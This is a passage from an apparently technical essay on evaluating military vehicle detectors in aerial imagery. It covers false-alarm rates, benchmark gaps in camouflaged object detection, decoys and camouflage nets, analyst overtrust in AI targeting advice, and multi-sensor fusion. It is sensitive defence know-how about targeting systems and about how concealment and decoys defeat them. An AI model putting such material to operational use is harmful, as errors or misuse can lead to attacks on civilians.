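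These pictures don't need to contain vehicles, so they are fairly easy to collect, but many are needed. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026), a paper on finding factory defects, points out that 150 target-free images cannot guarantee a 1% false positive rate with 95% confidence. A detector with a true rate of 1% would have a 22% chance of marking none of the 150. Supporting that guarantee takes 299 images without a false positive, and supporting the one-in-1,100 rate needed for 50% precision takes about 3,300. The images also have to be independent, which neighbouring tiles from one flight are not. The paper advises recalibrating when conditions shift, so a threshold set over deep January snow may need resetting in the thaw.

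A detector can produce few false alarms even on unfamiliar ground. One that finds flying aircraft in satellite images, described in *Measuring economic activity from space* (2021), produced 7.6 false alarms a month in the areas it had trained on and 10.1 in new areas. The two sets of areas may contain different numbers of airports, so the true increase could be larger or smaller, but both figures come to less than one false alarm per airport a month.

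### What mAP leaves out

A good mAP score gives little warning of these problems. If testers ran the detector from the opening example on 1,000 tiles that each held a vehicle, it would find 900. If it also made a false report in 1% of the tiles, that would add only 10 false alarms, and its precision would be 99%, compared with 8% for the same detector over mostly empty ground.

Aerial benchmarks tend to contain many targets. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) describe them in *SIMPL* as relatively idealistic, with hundreds or thousands of labelled objects in hundreds of square kilometres. They note that someone looking for a rare object can buy and inspect a large collection of images without finding enough examples to train a detector.

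False alarms that score lower than the last correct report also do not affect mAP. If the detector in the earlier example with 12 reports made 1,000 more false alarms like this, its average precision would still be 0.72, but an analyst using a low threshold would see all 1,000.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *From COCO to COCO-FP*, tested how detectors score when a benchmark includes pictures without targets. They added 3,772 such pictures to the 5,000 in COCO's standard test set. Some show dugongs, which detectors often mark as bears. The score at an overlap of 0.5 fell by 7.1 points for YOLOv9-E, from 72.8 to 65.7, but by only 2.9 points for Cascade R-CNN, an older two-stage detector. YOLOv5-X scored lower than two newer detectors on the original set but higher than both on the expanded one. A buyer worried about false alarms could therefore choose the wrong model by relying on the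 usual ranking.

These drops are larger than ordinary pictures would cause, because Liu and colleagues chose pictures that had already fooled another strong detector. Perhaps more worryingly, they also found that false positives on background objects stayed high on the original COCO set, even as mAP rose from 40.1 for Mask R-CNN to 55.6 for YOLOv9 and other kinds of error became less common.

### Clutter in snow and mountains

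In radar engineering, clutter is anything other than a target that can set off a detector. In *Discriminating Targets from Clutter*, Kreithen et al. (1993) separate natural from man-made clutter and remove them at different stages. The distinction is also useful for cameras, because a detector that has learned to ignore rocks may still mark every tractor as a target.

| Source | When to expect it | Evidence that it is not a target |
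|---|---|---|
| Bare rock in snow | Windy ridges; thin or old snow | Same shape in pictures from before the snow |
| Melt patches | Thaw, especially on sunny slopes | Outline grows from day to day |
| Shadows | Low sun | Position changes within an hour or two |
| Warm boulders | Thermal images after a sunny day | Heat fades overnight |
| Wrecks | After fighting | Damage; no engine heat or fresh tracks |
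| Civilian vehicles | Roads, farms, villages | Fine detail, or information from outside the image |

Several of these checks would also discard real targets. A tank parked for three days under fresh snow has no engine heat or new tracks either. Comparing new images with old ones, as the radar system above was designed to do, removes false alarms from rocks that were there last week but not from a melt patch that opened yesterday.

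Whether a wreck counts as a false positive depends on the task. A burnt-out tank is a correct detection for someone mapping a battlefield but a false alarm for someone looking for working tanks. Testers need to decide which applies before they score any results.

Novak and colleagues tested their radar classifier on 499 images of a Humvee and an army truck, neither of which was in its training set. At a resolution of one metre, it correctly rejected 197 and misidentified the other 302 as vehicles from its training set, most often the M113 armoured carrier. At 0.3 metres, it rejected 438. The false alarm rates in the table above cover only clutter, not vehicles of the wrong type, so the real rate on a busy road could be much higher than 0.1 per square kilometre. Civilian vehicles might be easier or harder to reject than these two.

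Published counts of false alarms caused by rocks, melt patches and shadows in snow are much harder to find. A tester would have to fly over empty ground where the detector will be used and record the cause of each false alarm, because the tester could not tell from a total alone whether the detector needs more training images of rocks or a finer sensor.

### The analyst as a safeguard

Human review is the usual protection against false alarms, but it works less well when nearly all alarms are false, as in the snow example, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that searchers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts. Later studies found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners, according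 to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. If the analyst in the snow example missed 30% of targets, they would confirm an average of 3.5 of the 5 detected vehicles, and the combined recall of detector and analyst would be 35%. If the analyst also wrongly confirmed 1% of the 500 false alarms, the final list would contain more false targets than real ones.

The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe's group, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to answer more slowly. The only one that helped was mixing in bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether they were right, but it also increased false alarms. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 members of the public and attributed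 most of the misses to wandering attention. If that is right, shorter shifts might reduce misses.

The missile-site search is a counterexample. Only 0.7% of the candidates were real, yet the six reviewers together accepted 85 of the 90 real sites they saw (15 each) and only three false ones. The sites were large, each candidate was in the centre of its picture, and the work took an hour or less. The software also showed the highest-scoring candidates in each area first, so the real sites probably came early, while the reviewers were fresh. An analyst telling snowy boulders from trucks on a night shift has few of these advantages, but sorting the alarms by score takes no extra effort and seems worth copying.

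The workload also depends on how long each alarm takes to check. At 1.2 seconds each, the 505 alarms in snow take ten minutes. At 20 seconds each, they take almost three hours, while the 109 alarms in clear conditions take 36 minutes. *Do Object Detection Localization Errors Affect Human Performance and Trust?* (2024) gave people pictures of sea creatures with boxes already drawn on them. When half of the boxes were false, people made more errors than with correct boxes and took longer, at about 22 seconds a picture. When half of the correct boxes were missing, they made more errors but spent no extra time, perhaps because nothing prompted them to look again.

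Reviewers can also trust a machine too much. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people saw a quick series of pictures in a simulated drone mission, then decided whether places held enemies or civilians. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people changed their answer 58% of the time, and accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. The marks that gave the answer had disappeared, so participants had to rely on memory, and the task was not meant to model military procedure. An analyst who can zoom in on an alarm should be harder to sway, so 58% is probably too high for image review.

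In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. But people don't always accept what a machine reports. Participants in *Robots in the moral loop*, a military field study, often distrusted a robot's advice, though that advice concerned ethics and not what was in a picture. The analysts in Somalia also gave up on Maven's flickering marks. A tester can measure both tendencies by giving analysts a mixture of true and false alarms and counting how many of each they accept.

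### When a false positive leads to an attack

Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. An honest mistake is not usually a war crime, but a commander who knows that only one alarm in a hundred is right can hardly treat an alarm as verification.

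Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, lists attacks that killed civilians and that he thinks automation contributed to. They include the 2021 drone strike in Kabul, which killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and the 2015 attack on a hospital in Kunduz, which killed 42. Automation's role is doubtful in at least the Kabul case, since the US Air Force's review blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, among other errors. Confirmation bias is still a reason for concern about detectors, because if a crew already suspects a car, a false alarm on it would look like independent evidence.

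## Testing camouflage detectors on scenes with nothing hidden

Camouflaged object detection (COD) is the task of outlining objects that blend into their surroundings. A military unit might want a COD model to find hidden enemy vehicles. Researchers usually test these models only on pictures that contain a hidden object, so the scores don't measure false alarm rates. Two papers from 2026 added pictures with nothing hidden, and some models that had scored well on the usual pictures outlined something in nearly all of the added ones.

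### What the standard datasets contain

*Concealed Object Detection* (Fan, Ji and colleagues, 2021) defines the task pixel by pixel. The model gives a pixel the value 1 if it belongs to a hidden object and 0 if it doesn't. The resulting outline, called a mask, has no class label, so the model doesn't distinguish a soldier from an owl.

*A Survey of Camouflaged Object Detection and Beyond* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the four datasets that most papers use. The counts in the table include only pictures with a hidden object.

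| Dataset | Total | Used for training | Used for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMO | 1,250 | 1,000 | 250 |
| COD10K | 5,066 | 3,040 | 2,026 |
| NC4K | 4,121 | 0 | 4,121 |
| CHAMELEON | 76 | 0 | 76 |

The usual training set is 4,040 pictures, all of which contain a hidden object. *Simultaneously Localize, Segment and Rank the Camouflaged Objects* (2021) introduced NC4K to test how well models generalise, but only to new pictures of hidden objects. *Modality-Specific Hierarchical Enhancement for RGB-D Camouflaged Object Detection* (2026) still trains on the same 4,040 pictures and tests on the rest.

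Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), who made CAMO, pointed out in *Anabranch Network for Camouflaged Object Segmentation* that a real picture may have no hidden object in it. They gave their network an extra branch to estimate the probability that a picture contains one, and CAMO has a companion set of 1,250 ordinary photographs from COCO. Fan and colleagues also collected 4,934 pictures without hidden objects for COD10K. About 3,000 show objects in plain view, and 1,934 show scenes such as forest, snow, grassland and sky. But they reported their main results only on the 2,026 test pictures that had a hidden object, and later papers mostly did the same.

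Labelling time is unlikely to be the reason, since outlining a hidden object for COD10K took about an hour per picture, while an empty scene needs no outline. But it can be hard to be sure that a scene is empty, because the person labelling it could overlook a well-hidden object. Some "false positives" on downloaded pictures may be real objects that nobody noticed.

### Why the usual scores need a hidden object

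COD papers mainly report four scores. The F-measure combines precision and recall, counted in pixels:

F = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

Here P is precision, R is recall, and β² is usually 0.3, which gives precision more weight. If an object covers 1,000 pixels and the model outlines 1,200, of which 900 are correct, P is 0.75, R is 0.90 and F is 0.78. In an empty scene the object has no pixels, so R is zero divided by zero and F is undefined.

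Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average absolute difference between the predicted and true values over all pixels. It can be calculated for an empty scene, but the result can be very misleading. Hidden objects in COD10K cover 8.94% of the picture on average, so a model that left every picture blank would have an error of about 0.089. SINet, which Fan and colleagues proposed, had an error of 0.037. If a model outlines a rock that covers 2% of an empty scene, its error on that scene is only 0.02. Including empty scenes in the usual average could therefore improve a model's score even if it raised a false alarm in every one.

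The other two scores, the S-measure and E-measure, compare the structure and alignment of the two masks, both locally and across the whole image. None of the four scores measures how many empty scenes trigger a false alarm.

Military detectors usually draw boxes around objects. In *Toward Realistic Camouflaged Object Detection*, Xin, Wu and colleagues (2025) added boxes and class labels to three of the datasets. They call the task "realistic" because a search or a strike needs an object's location, not its exact outline. Their version of COD10K has 4,000 test pictures, about twice the number with hidden objects in the original test set, so it presumably includes pictures with nothing hidden. They report mean average precision (mAP), which ranged from 3.8 for YOLOv7-L to 60.6 for an adapted Grounding DINO, but give no separate false alarm rate for those pictures.

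### OPC16K

OPC16K, released in August 2026, was built to measure these false alarms. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Is There Really a Camouflaged Object?*, gathered 16,245 pictures from 14 sources and sorted them into three groups:

| Group | Total | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camouflaged object | 9,000 | 3,790 | 5,210 |
| Empty background | 3,050 | 2,050 | 1,000 |
| Ordinary object, not camouflaged | 4,195 | 2,195 | 2,000 |

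The first test used three existing models as published. RUN falsely detected a camouflaged object in 94.8% of the empty scenes and in every picture of an ordinary object. CamoDiffusion's false positive rates were similar, at 95.3% and 100%. USCNet's rate was much lower on empty scenes, at 20.2%, but was still 78.4% on pictures of ordinary objects.

USCNet's advantage probably comes from its training. *Rethinking Detecting Salient and Camouflaged Objects in Unconstrained Scenes* (2024) introduced USCNet together with USC12K, a dataset that includes empty scenes and objects in plain view. RUN was trained only on pictures that contained something to outline, so it was never trained to leave a picture blank.

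The two groups of false positives matter differently to an army. Marking empty ground is always a false alarm, but marking an ordinary object is an error only because the task is to find *camouflaged* objects. A unit looking for tanks would also want to find one in plain view. RUN's 100% is therefore less alarming than it sounds, although a model that outlines every cow and tractor would still waste an analyst's time.

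The rule for counting errors may also inflate the rates. When Chen and colleagues converted the retrained models' masks into one answer per picture, they treated a picture as empty only if the model marked no pixels. If they applied the same rule to the published models, a few stray pixels that an analyst might never notice would have counted as a false positive.

### What retraining changed

Chen and colleagues then retrained five existing models on OPC16K, with a separate output for ordinary objects, and compared them with their own model, OPCNet. "Hidden objects recognised" is the share of camouflaged-object pictures that the model put in the right group.

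| Model | Hidden objects recognised | False positives, empty scenes | False positives, ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SINet | 81.4% | 14.2% | 19.6% |
| VSCode | 85.6% | 7.4% | 9.3% |
| RUN | 89.2% | 7.6% | 21.8% |
| CamoDiffusion | 90.9% | 8.4% | 18.2% |
| USCNet | 90.5% | 17.9% | 32.1% |
| OPCNet | 93.0% | 5.0% | 18.1% |

RUN's false-positive rate on empty scenes fell from 94.8% to 7.6%, a much larger change than the 2.6-point gap between RUN and OPCNet. Most of the improvement seems to come from the training pictures and the extra output, which an army could add to a model it already has. USCNet, which had already trained on empty scenes, barely improved on them.

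The paper's text states that OPCNet has the lowest false positive rate on both groups, but its results table lists 9.3% for VSCode on ordinary objects, about half of OPCNet's 18.1%. VSCode isn't necessarily the better model, because it also recognised fewer hidden objects, and a different threshold might have brought the two models' results closer together. For every 1,000 pictures in each group, OPCNet recognised 74 more hidden objects than VSCode and wrongly reported 88 more ordinary ones. Which model is preferable depends on how many ordinary objects are in the area and how serious a miss would be.

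Chen and colleagues tried to prevent shortcuts like the one in the tank story. They report that 1,754 of the 3,000 ordinary-object pictures in USC12K show things that rarely appear in camouflage datasets, such as furniture and sports balls, so a network could learn to reject chairs without learning anything about camouflage. In OPC16K, they matched the kinds of ordinary object to the kinds of hidden object, and when they had too few pictures of snakes and insects, they added more from specialist collections.

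This may have created another shortcut. If many of the plainly visible snakes come from a collection used to identify snake species, a network might recognise that collection's typical framing or image quality. Chen and colleagues removed near-duplicates, but they split the empty and ordinary pictures at random, so the same sources probably supply both training and test pictures. The false positive rates could be higher on pictures from a source not used in training.

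### OPCNet's two-stage decision

OPCNet first predicts whether the picture contains any object and, if it does, whether that object is camouflaged. For the first stage, it averages its deepest features over the whole picture and passes them to a small classifier, which gives the probability p_obj that an object is present. If p_obj is 0.5 or less, OPCNet treats the picture as empty.

Otherwise the network makes a rough outline of the object and compares the features inside it with those outside. A white truck on snow would have fairly similar features on both sides of the outline, while a green truck would not. A second classifier uses this comparison to give a probability, p_pres. If p_pres is above 0.5, OPCNet reports a camouflaged object, and if not, an ordinary one. For example, OPCNet would report an ordinary object in a picture with a p_obj of 0.9 and a p_pres of 0.3.

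OPCNet also multiplies the two probabilities together and uses the result to weaken the features from which it draws the mask, by up to half. This mostly improved the outlines. Adding it to the version that already compared inside with outside cut false positives only from 5.3% to 5.0% on empty scenes and from 18.3% to 18.1% on ordinary objects. The last change is about four pictures out of 2,000, which could easily be chance.

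In military use, the second stage could discard targets. A green truck on snow is an ordinary object under these rules, so OPCNet would be right to leave it out, but a unit looking for trucks would miss it. Such a unit might do better to report everything that passes the first stage and use a standard object detector to identify what each object is. It would then have to measure the false positive rate again, because the rates in the table are for both stages together.

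Both thresholds are the default of 0.5, not values chosen for a particular search. Hidden objects are also far more common in OPC16K than they would be in a real search. They appear in 63% of the test pictures, so about 92% of OPCNet's reports of a camouflaged object are correct. If one scene in 1,000 held a target and the rest were empty, the base-rate formula from the previous section would give a precision of 1.8%, or about 50 false alarms for each target found.

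Chen and colleagues also changed how they score the outlines. A camouflaged-object picture that a model puts in the wrong group gets the worst possible score, an MAE of 1. This rule raises OPCNet's error from 0.038 to 0.105, and two thirds of the higher figure comes from the 7% of pictures it got wrong. The new score shows misses better, but readers still have to check separate columns for false alarms.

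### Removing the object from the picture

In OPC16K, the empty scenes show different places from the scenes with hidden objects, so a model can still use the place as a clue. Li, Yoshie and Ieiri (2026), in *CFCamo*, avoided this by making an empty copy of each test picture with inpainting software, which replaces a chosen area with plausible background. The two pictures have the same light, plants and ground, and ideally differ only in the missing object. The resulting dataset, CF-COD, has 2,352 pairs made from the test pictures of CAMO, CHAMELEON and COD10K.

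A model gets a pair right if it draws a box on the original and answers that nothing is hidden in the copy. A model that always draws a box scores zero, as does one that always answers that nothing is hidden.

The models in this test take a picture and a written instruction. One of them, Seg-R1-7B, had done well on the usual scores. Li, Yoshie and Ieiri added the option of answering "no camouflage" to its instructions, but it still drew a box on 38% of the emptied COD10K pictures. The test is slightly unfair to the model, which hadn't been trained to use that option. But a unit that added the option to an existing model's instructions without retraining it would be using the model in the same way.

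CFCamo is their own model, which they trained on pairs. These are the results on COD10K, where "base model" is the general-purpose model that CFCamo started from:

| Model | Drew a box on the original | Abstained on the emptied copy | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (Qwen3-VL-4B) | 73.9% | 88.7% | 64.6% |
| Seg-R1-7B | 81.2% | 62.1% | 48.5% |
| CFCamo | 92.3% | 95.3% | 87.7% |

CFCamo got 80.0% of pairs right on CAMO and 90.8% on CHAMELEON, though CHAMELEON has only 76 pairs.

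The score for pairs accepts any valid box on the original, wherever it is, so a model could box a bush beside a hidden owl and still get the pair right. This probably doesn't happen often, because CFCamo's outlines score well on the standard test. Still, a military test should also require the box to overlap the target.

The clearest evidence against the usual scores comes from a version of CFCamo trained only on the originals. Both versions in this table use a cheaper form of training that adjusts only a small set of added weights:

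| Training pictures | S-measure on COD10K | Drew a box on the original | Abstained on the emptied copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals and emptied copies | 0.875 | 94.0% | 94.2% |
| Originals only | 0.879 | 99.9% | 1.4% |

A buyer comparing S-measures would slightly prefer the second model, which almost never answers that a picture is empty. The standard test could hardly have revealed this, because its instructions state that the picture contains a camouflaged object and don't allow the model to answer otherwise.

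### The trade between detecting and abstaining

Adding empty pictures to the training set can also make a model miss more hidden objects. Li, Yoshie and Ieiri trained the base model on sets of 1,000 examples, changing only the proportion of scenes with a hidden object to emptied scenes. They tested each version on the 250 CAMO pairs.

| Hidden to emptied examples | Drew a box on the original | Abstained on the emptied copy | Pairs right |
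|---|---|---|---|
| 3:1 | 90.4% | 49.2% | 42.8% |
| 2:1 | 87.6% | 57.6% | 46.4% |
| 1:1 | 70.0% | 87.2% | 59.2% |
| 1:2 | 18.4% | 99.6% | 18.4% |
| 1:3 | 16.4% | 100% | 16.4% |

The version trained on the 3:1 mix drew a box on about half of the emptied pictures. At 1:3 the model never raised a false alarm, but it missed five hidden objects out of six. Changing the mix has much the same effect as moving a confidence threshold. It is also quite a blunt control, since detection falls by more than 50 points between 1:1 and 1:2. (Elsewhere the paper gives the 1:1 model 72.0%, 86.4% and 61.2%, so differences of a couple of points here mean little.)

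CFCamo improved both rates by further training that scored its answers in pairs. Apart from points for a well-formed answer and an accurate outline, the reward for a pair is:

D₁ − D₂ + 2(A₂ − A₁) + D₁A₂

D is 1 if the model draws a box and A is 1 if it abstains, with subscript 1 for the original picture and 2 for the emptied copy. Drawing a box on the original and abstaining on the copy earns 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, while getting both wrong earns −3. Drawing a box on both earns 1 − 1 = 0, and abstaining on both earns 2(1 − 1) = 0. The model therefore gains nothing from this part of the reward by drawing boxes more or less often overall, and has to respond to the difference between the two pictures.

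Li, Yoshie and Ieiri conclude that changing the mix is not enough and that the paired reward is needed. The evidence is suggestive at best. The models in the table learned from only 1,000 examples, while CFCamo was then trained on about 2,020 pairs, so part of its advantage could come from more data. The OPC16K results also count against their conclusion. RUN was trained without a paired reward, on 3,790 pictures with a hidden object and 4,245 empty ones, and recognised 89.2% of hidden objects with 7.6% false positives on empty scenes. The tests differ too much to compare the scores directly, but ordinary training with enough empty pictures seems to work reasonably well for some models.

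A model that answers in text can also fail to give a usable answer. When the less resource-intensive version of CFCamo trained for longer, the share of its answers in the required format fell from 100% to 3%, although it could apparently still locate the objects. If the software around such a model treats an unreadable answer as "nothing found", each one could be a miss that no analyst sees, so a test should count unreadable answers separately.

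### Would the results hold for vehicles in snow?

The main doubt about CFCamo comes from the inpainting, which may leave traces such as a slightly smooth patch. The same software made the emptied pictures for training and testing, so CFCamo could have learned to abstain when a picture shows signs of editing. The base model, which had no such training, also abstained on 88.7% of the emptied COD10K pictures, so a model doesn't need the traces to do well. But the traces could still explain some of CFCamo's improvement.

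One way to check whether a model is reacting to the editing would be to inpaint a patch of bare ground and leave the hidden object in place. If the model then abstains, the editing is probably the reason. Another would be to run CFCamo on COD10K's 1,934 real, unedited background scenes. Inpainting can also leave behind a shadow or part of an object, in which case a box there is not entirely a mistake. Li, Yoshie and Ieiri leave the effect of inpainting quality to future work.

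The subjects are also very different from military vehicles. All but 15 of COD10K's 2,026 test pictures fall into classes called flying, terrestrial, aquatic and amphibian, and 474 of them are aquatic. CAMO includes some soldiers, and its animals appear in settings that include mountains and snow, but none of these papers gives separate scores for the soldiers or those settings. Xiao and colleagues list 17 still-image and video datasets and describe only one, MHCD2022, as military. It has 3,000 pictures, and they don't list any without camouflage, so it seems to have the same gap as the others.

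Size may be an even bigger obstacle. The hidden animals cover nearly 9% of the picture on average. A car seen from 250 metres up in the Swedish drone footage is about 20 pixels by 9, which is less than 0.01% of a 1920 × 1080 frame, or about a thousandth of the animals' share. Even the smallest hidden objects in COD10K cover 0.01% of the picture, slightly more than the car does. OPCNet shrinks every picture to 512 × 512 pixels, which would reduce the car to about 5 pixels by 4.

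Cutting the frame into tiles would keep the car at 20 pixels, but each tile is another chance for a false alarm. Covering the frame takes 12 tiles of 512 × 512 pixels. If OPCNet kept its 5% false positive rate on each tile, an empty frame would produce 0.6 false alarms on average, or about six per square kilometre at that height. This is in the same range as the ten per square kilometre reported for Maven. However, nobody has shown that the 5% rate would hold on a mountainside, where melt patches and bare rock might well raise it.

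When the model in either paper finds nothing, its output is that nothing is hidden. Neither model has a separate output for scenes where visibility is too poor to tell, so both would probably classify a parked column under thick fog as an empty scene. Recording that area as searched and clear would be worse than a false alarm, because no one would have a reason to look again. Counting an area as not searched when measured visibility falls below a set limit would be safer than relying on the model to abstain.

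The design of the tests does carry over to vehicles in snow. OPC16K's three groups would become hidden vehicles, empty ground, and ordinary objects such as farm machinery, all photographed in the same valleys so that the location doesn't reveal which group an image belongs to. The paired test needs no inpainting if the tester can photograph the site with and without the vehicle. In snow, the tester should take the empty picture first, because a vehicle leaves tracks when it drives away.

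## Testing against camouflage nets, painted patterns and decoys

Nets, cut branches and paint can hide a vehicle from a detector or make a visible vehicle look like another type. A decoy can make the detector report a vehicle that doesn't exist. A model may perform well on one of these problems and badly on the others, so testers need separate scores for finding concealed vehicles, identifying their type and rejecting decoys.

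The tester can get the first two scores from the same boxes by counting them once without labels and once with labels, as in the earlier example with 12 reports. The decoy score requires decoys in the test area and a table that lists them separately from everything else.

### When the shape is there and the label is wrong

Raising the confidence threshold removes many false detections of boulders, because most boulders look only roughly like vehicles and many of them score low. Decoys are built to look like tanks and may score as high as real ones. In that case, any threshold that removes the decoys removes the tanks too. Training on empty scenes greatly reduced false alarms in the camouflage tests of the previous section, but it would probably not help much with decoys, because a scene with a decoy does contain a tank-shaped object.

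A confusion table has a row for each kind of object that was present and a column for each answer the model gave. These figures are invented, for a model that has "decoy" as one of its classes:

| What was there | "Tank" | "Truck" | "Decoy" | No report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 70 | 8 | 12 | 10 | 100 |
| Truck | 5 | 80 | 3 | 12 | 100 |
| Decoy tank | 45 | 5 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| Empty ground (20 km²) | 6 | 9 | 1 | – | – |

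The decoy acceptance rate is the number of decoys that the model reports as real targets, divided by the number of decoys in view. This model labelled 45 of the 100 decoys as tanks and 5 as trucks, so its rate is 50%. Reports on empty ground count towards the false alarm rate, which is 15 false vehicles over 20 square kilometres, or 0.75 per square kilometre. If a tester added the two kinds of error together, the total would depend mostly on how many decoys the tester put out.

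A low acceptance rate means little on its own, since a detector that never reports anything accepts no decoys. Readers need to compare the rate with the share of real tanks that the model reports as real vehicles, here 78%. They also need to know the denominator, because dividing by only the 80 decoys that the model marked in some way would give 62.5% instead of 50%.

A decoy class can also lead a model to dismiss real tanks, as this one did with 12. If the software hides decoys from the analyst, the analyst will miss those 12 as well as the 10 the model never marked. Showing decoys under their own label would be safer. Many detectors have no decoy class, so they can only mark a decoy as a real vehicle or leave it unmarked. This model recognises 30 decoys. If it had no decoy class and labelled 25 of those as tanks, its acceptance rate would rise to 75%.

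The harm done by a given decoy acceptance rate depends on how many decoys the enemy uses. In an area with 20 tanks and 20 decoys, this model would label 14 tanks and 9 decoys as tanks, so 61% of its tank reports would be correct. With 60 decoys, 34% would be correct. Testers can measure the acceptance rate, but they usually have to guess the number of decoys.

A model may mistake many decoys for tanks because the pictures contain nothing that distinguishes them, rather than because it was poorly trained. Testers can check by giving the same pictures to experienced analysts. If the model and the analysts both accept half of the decoys, more training images will probably do little, though a closer look or another sensor might help. If the analysts accept only a tenth, the pictures contain clues that the model isn't using.

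### Naming vehicles under foliage and nets

Stein and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO tested how well a detector could name vehicles under real camouflage. In this study, mentioned earlier, the detector was trained on 360 pictures of uncamouflaged vehicles and scored 30 points lower on camouflaged ones. The training pictures covered 15 types of vehicle, but the researchers could find pictures of camouflaged examples for only seven. These show foliage, netting or multi-spectral covers, which are meant to make a vehicle less visible in several wavelength bands.

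The last two columns give the scores after the researchers added artificial camouflage to some of the training pictures. For the first, an image generator worked from text instructions alone, and a quarter of the training mix was artificial. For the second, the generator had also learned from a few real examples, and half was artificial.

| Camouflage | Test pictures | Vehicle types | Baseline mAP | Loss | Text instructions, 25% | Real examples, 50% |
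|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 190 | 7 | 86.6 | – | 87.7 | 85.6 |
| Foliage | 93 | 7 | 54.1 | 32.5 | 74.2 | 62.9 |
| Netting | 141 | 7 | 60.4 | 26.2 | 74.8 | 72.3 |
| Multi-spectral | 69 | 4 | 75.4 | 11.2 | 70.9 | 79.8 |
| All camouflaged | 303 | 7 | 56.8 | 29.8 | 69.9 | 64.9 |

Foliage and nets lowered the score most. Stein and colleagues think this is because both break up a vehicle's outline, while a multi-spectral cover changes the surface but leaves the shape mostly intact. That is plausible, but the 11-point loss for multi-spectral covers isn't strictly comparable with the other two losses, because those pictures show only four of the seven vehicle types and mAP normally leaves out types that don't appear in the test set. If the detector labels a Leopard 2 tank as a PzH 2000 howitzer, the mistake lowers the howitzer's precision only if the test set contains PzH 2000s, and this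 group has none. The pictures also came from the web and are presumably ordinary photographs, so they can't show how well the covers work in thermal bands.

The test measures how well a model identifies vehicle types far more than how well it finds vehicles, because most of the pictures are close-ups taken from the ground. Six of the seven types have a turret, a barrel and tracks, so they are easy to confuse once leaves hide the details. For a unit that only needs to know that an armoured vehicle is under the net, the drop in score might be much smaller than 30 points. Scoring the same boxes with every label changed to "vehicle" would measure this, but the paper doesn't give that score. But a net might hide a vehicle completely from a drone at 250 metres, and close-ups can't show how often that would happen.

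### What the generated pictures added

The paper's summary lists gains of 20.1 points for foliage, 14.4 for netting and 4.4 for multi-spectral covers, but no single detector achieved all three. The detector with the foliage and netting gains lost 4.5 points on multi-spectral covers. The one that gained 4.4 points on those covers gained only 8.8 on foliage and 11.9 on netting. A compromise version, which used the generator trained on real examples but limited artificial pictures to a quarter of the mix, gained 14.8 points on foliage, 13.9 on netting and 1.1 on multi-spectral covers.

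The changes for multi-spectral covers are also small compared with the variation between training runs. Each figure averages three runs, and the standard deviation for these covers reached 6.4 points in one version. The gains for foliage and netting are much larger than the variation, so they are probably real.

The generator needed very few real examples. The researchers took 14 photographs of vehicles under multi-spectral covers, used software to remove the covers, and trained the generator to put them back. They used 37 photographs for foliage and 24 for netting, but these examples didn't help, perhaps because the generator's earlier training already included plenty of leaves and nets. An army could probably collect 14 photographs of an unfamiliar cover within days of first seeing it, which makes this approach attractive even if the gain is modest.

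When the researchers raised the share of artificial pictures from a quarter to a half, the gain from text instructions alone fell from 13.1 points to 4.7 over all camouflaged pictures. They seem to have chosen a quarter after seeing the test scores, so the gain would probably be somewhat smaller than 13.1 on a new set of pictures. A detector trained only on artificial pictures from a different generator scored 30.0 on camouflaged vehicles and 28.4 on uncamouflaged ones, far below the detector trained without camouflaged examples. The researchers think it had learned the generator's flaws instead of the vehicles.

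About a tenth of the generated pictures had obvious faults, such as a missing or enlarged gun barrel, but removing them made no consistent difference. Plain black bars, the crude substitute for camouflage, gave 5.8 of the 13.1 points. Realism mattered more for foliage, where the bars added only 4.5 points and the generated pictures added 20.1.

The artificial foliage consisted of branches, hay and moss, and the artificial netting consisted of standard nets, tarpaulin and hessian. Neither included snow or white winter nets. The same method could add snow to summer pictures, but testing would still require real snow, just as testing with simulated fog requires real fog. The test set also had no decoys, so the results don't measure how often a detector accepts a decoy as real.

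### Voting between three cameras

Camouflage that works in one wavelength band may fail in another, so an army might gain more from using several cameras than from adding training images. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection*, tested this with a drone that carries three cameras side by side. The first is a thermal camera. The second, a spectral camera, splits red and near-infrared light into 25 narrow bands, which can separate materials that look the same to the eye. The third measures polarisation, the direction in which light waves vibrate. Smooth painted or metal surfaces often polarise reflected light differently from leaves and soil, so their edges can stand out.

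Each camera has its own YOLOv5 detector, which draws boxes around possible objects. The software maps all the boxes into one shared frame and reports an object if boxes from at least two cameras overlap. It keeps a box from a single camera only if the score is above 0.75. The team, mostly from Fuzhou University, collected 3,726 sets of matching pictures and used a fifth of them for testing.

The last column is an estimate from the paper's precision and recall, for every 1,000 labelled vehicles.

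| Input | mAP50 | Precision | Recall | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarisation | 77.2% | 91.7% | 61.6% | 56 |
| Spectral | 75.7% | 92.3% | 58.6% | 49 |
| Thermal | 73.1% | 87.3% | 52.2% | 76 |
| All three in one detector | 78.3% | 92.1% | 63.6% | 55 |
| Vote between three detectors | 82.7% | 89.9% | 70.4% | 79 |

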